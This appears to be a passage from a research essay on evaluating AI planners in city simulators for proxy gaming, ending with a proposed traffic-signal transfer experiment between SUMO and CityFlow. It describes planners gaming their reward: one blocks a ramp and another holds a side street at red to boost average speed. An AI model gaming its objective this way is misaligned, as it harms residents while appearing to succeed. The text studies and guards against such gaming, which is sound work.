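| Fairness between groups | The Manchester junction, with separate waits for drivers and pedestrians | Results by age, income or disability |

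The highway merge does badly on this list. It is a single task, its target combines everyone's commutes into one figure, and governments don't normally steer private cars. The epidemic simulator does better. It records each resident's age and health risk, so a tester could easily report results by group.

The first criterion may be the hardest for city simulators to meet. Rystrøm and colleagues mention two failures of automated government, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and MIDAS, Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud. Researchers often blame such failures on too much attention to the decision and too little to the steps before and after it. Most city simulators test only the decision. Even a benchmark that met all six criteria might not reveal gaming, because none of the criteria requires a target measure that is hidden from the planner.

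### Three claims that need different evidence

The easiest claim to support is that a particular proxy can be gamed, because one convincing example is enough. The tester needs a planner trained on the proxy, a target measure kept out of training, several training runs to rule out a fluke, and a look at individual residents to confirm that the harm is real. The blocked ramp meets this standard. To show that gaming is *common*, a researcher would have to collect proxies that engineers wrote in good faith and count how many fail.

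Showing that a remedy works takes more, even within one simulator. The tester has to choose the remedy's settings without looking at the target score, and those settings can decide the result. In the traffic simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues' best penalty prevented the gaming, but at a quarter of that strength the target score was nearly as bad as with no penalty. The tester should also report the worst training run and test whether the planner can get around the remedy with, for example, a larger network or longer training.

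No simulation can establish that a planner is safe to deploy. A planner that fails seriously in one run out of ten would still get through 30 simulated runs without a serious failure about 4% of the time, so that result rules out little more than frequent failures, and only in situations like the ones simulated. A city would also need evidence that the simulator had correctly predicted the effects of earlier changes, followed by a small, reversible trial. The trial would need separate results for each group, a way for residents to complain, and an official with the power to switch the planner off. A failure in the simulator is still a good reason to stop and investigate before any such trial.

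### Testing transfer between simulators

An intermediate step would be to check whether gaming in one simulator predicts gaming in another. Traffic signals suit this test because SUMO and CityFlow can both run the same junctions. The experiment could use a busy main road with a quiet side street and reward the planner for average speed. Holding the side street at red should then raise the reward, much as blocking the ramp did. The true target would be every vehicle's delay, counted from its planned departure and including vehicles that never arrive.

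The researchers would train one group of planners in SUMO on average speed, a second on the target, and a third on average speed with a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour. Each group would include several network sizes, with at least ten training runs per size. They would record their predictions for CityFlow before running the trained planners there with the same roads, trips and sensor readings and no further training.

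The planners trained on the target show how much the move alone hurts performance. Suppose their average side-street wait rises from 30 seconds in SUMO to 40 in CityFlow. If the wait under the speed-trained planners rises from 300 seconds to 400, the gaming has carried over. If it falls to 45, the gaming probably depended on some detail of SUMO. The researchers should then train new planners on average speed in CityFlow. If these also cause long side-street waits, the proxy leads to gaming in both programs, even though the first planners' method didn't transfer. The third group would show whether a penalty tuned in one simulator still works in the other.

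A positive result would be evidence that the same proxy would cause trouble on a real street. A negative result would be less informative, because both programs might leave out the same thing, such as drivers who change their route to avoid a red light. The researchers could repeat the experiment with simulated drivers who can change their route.
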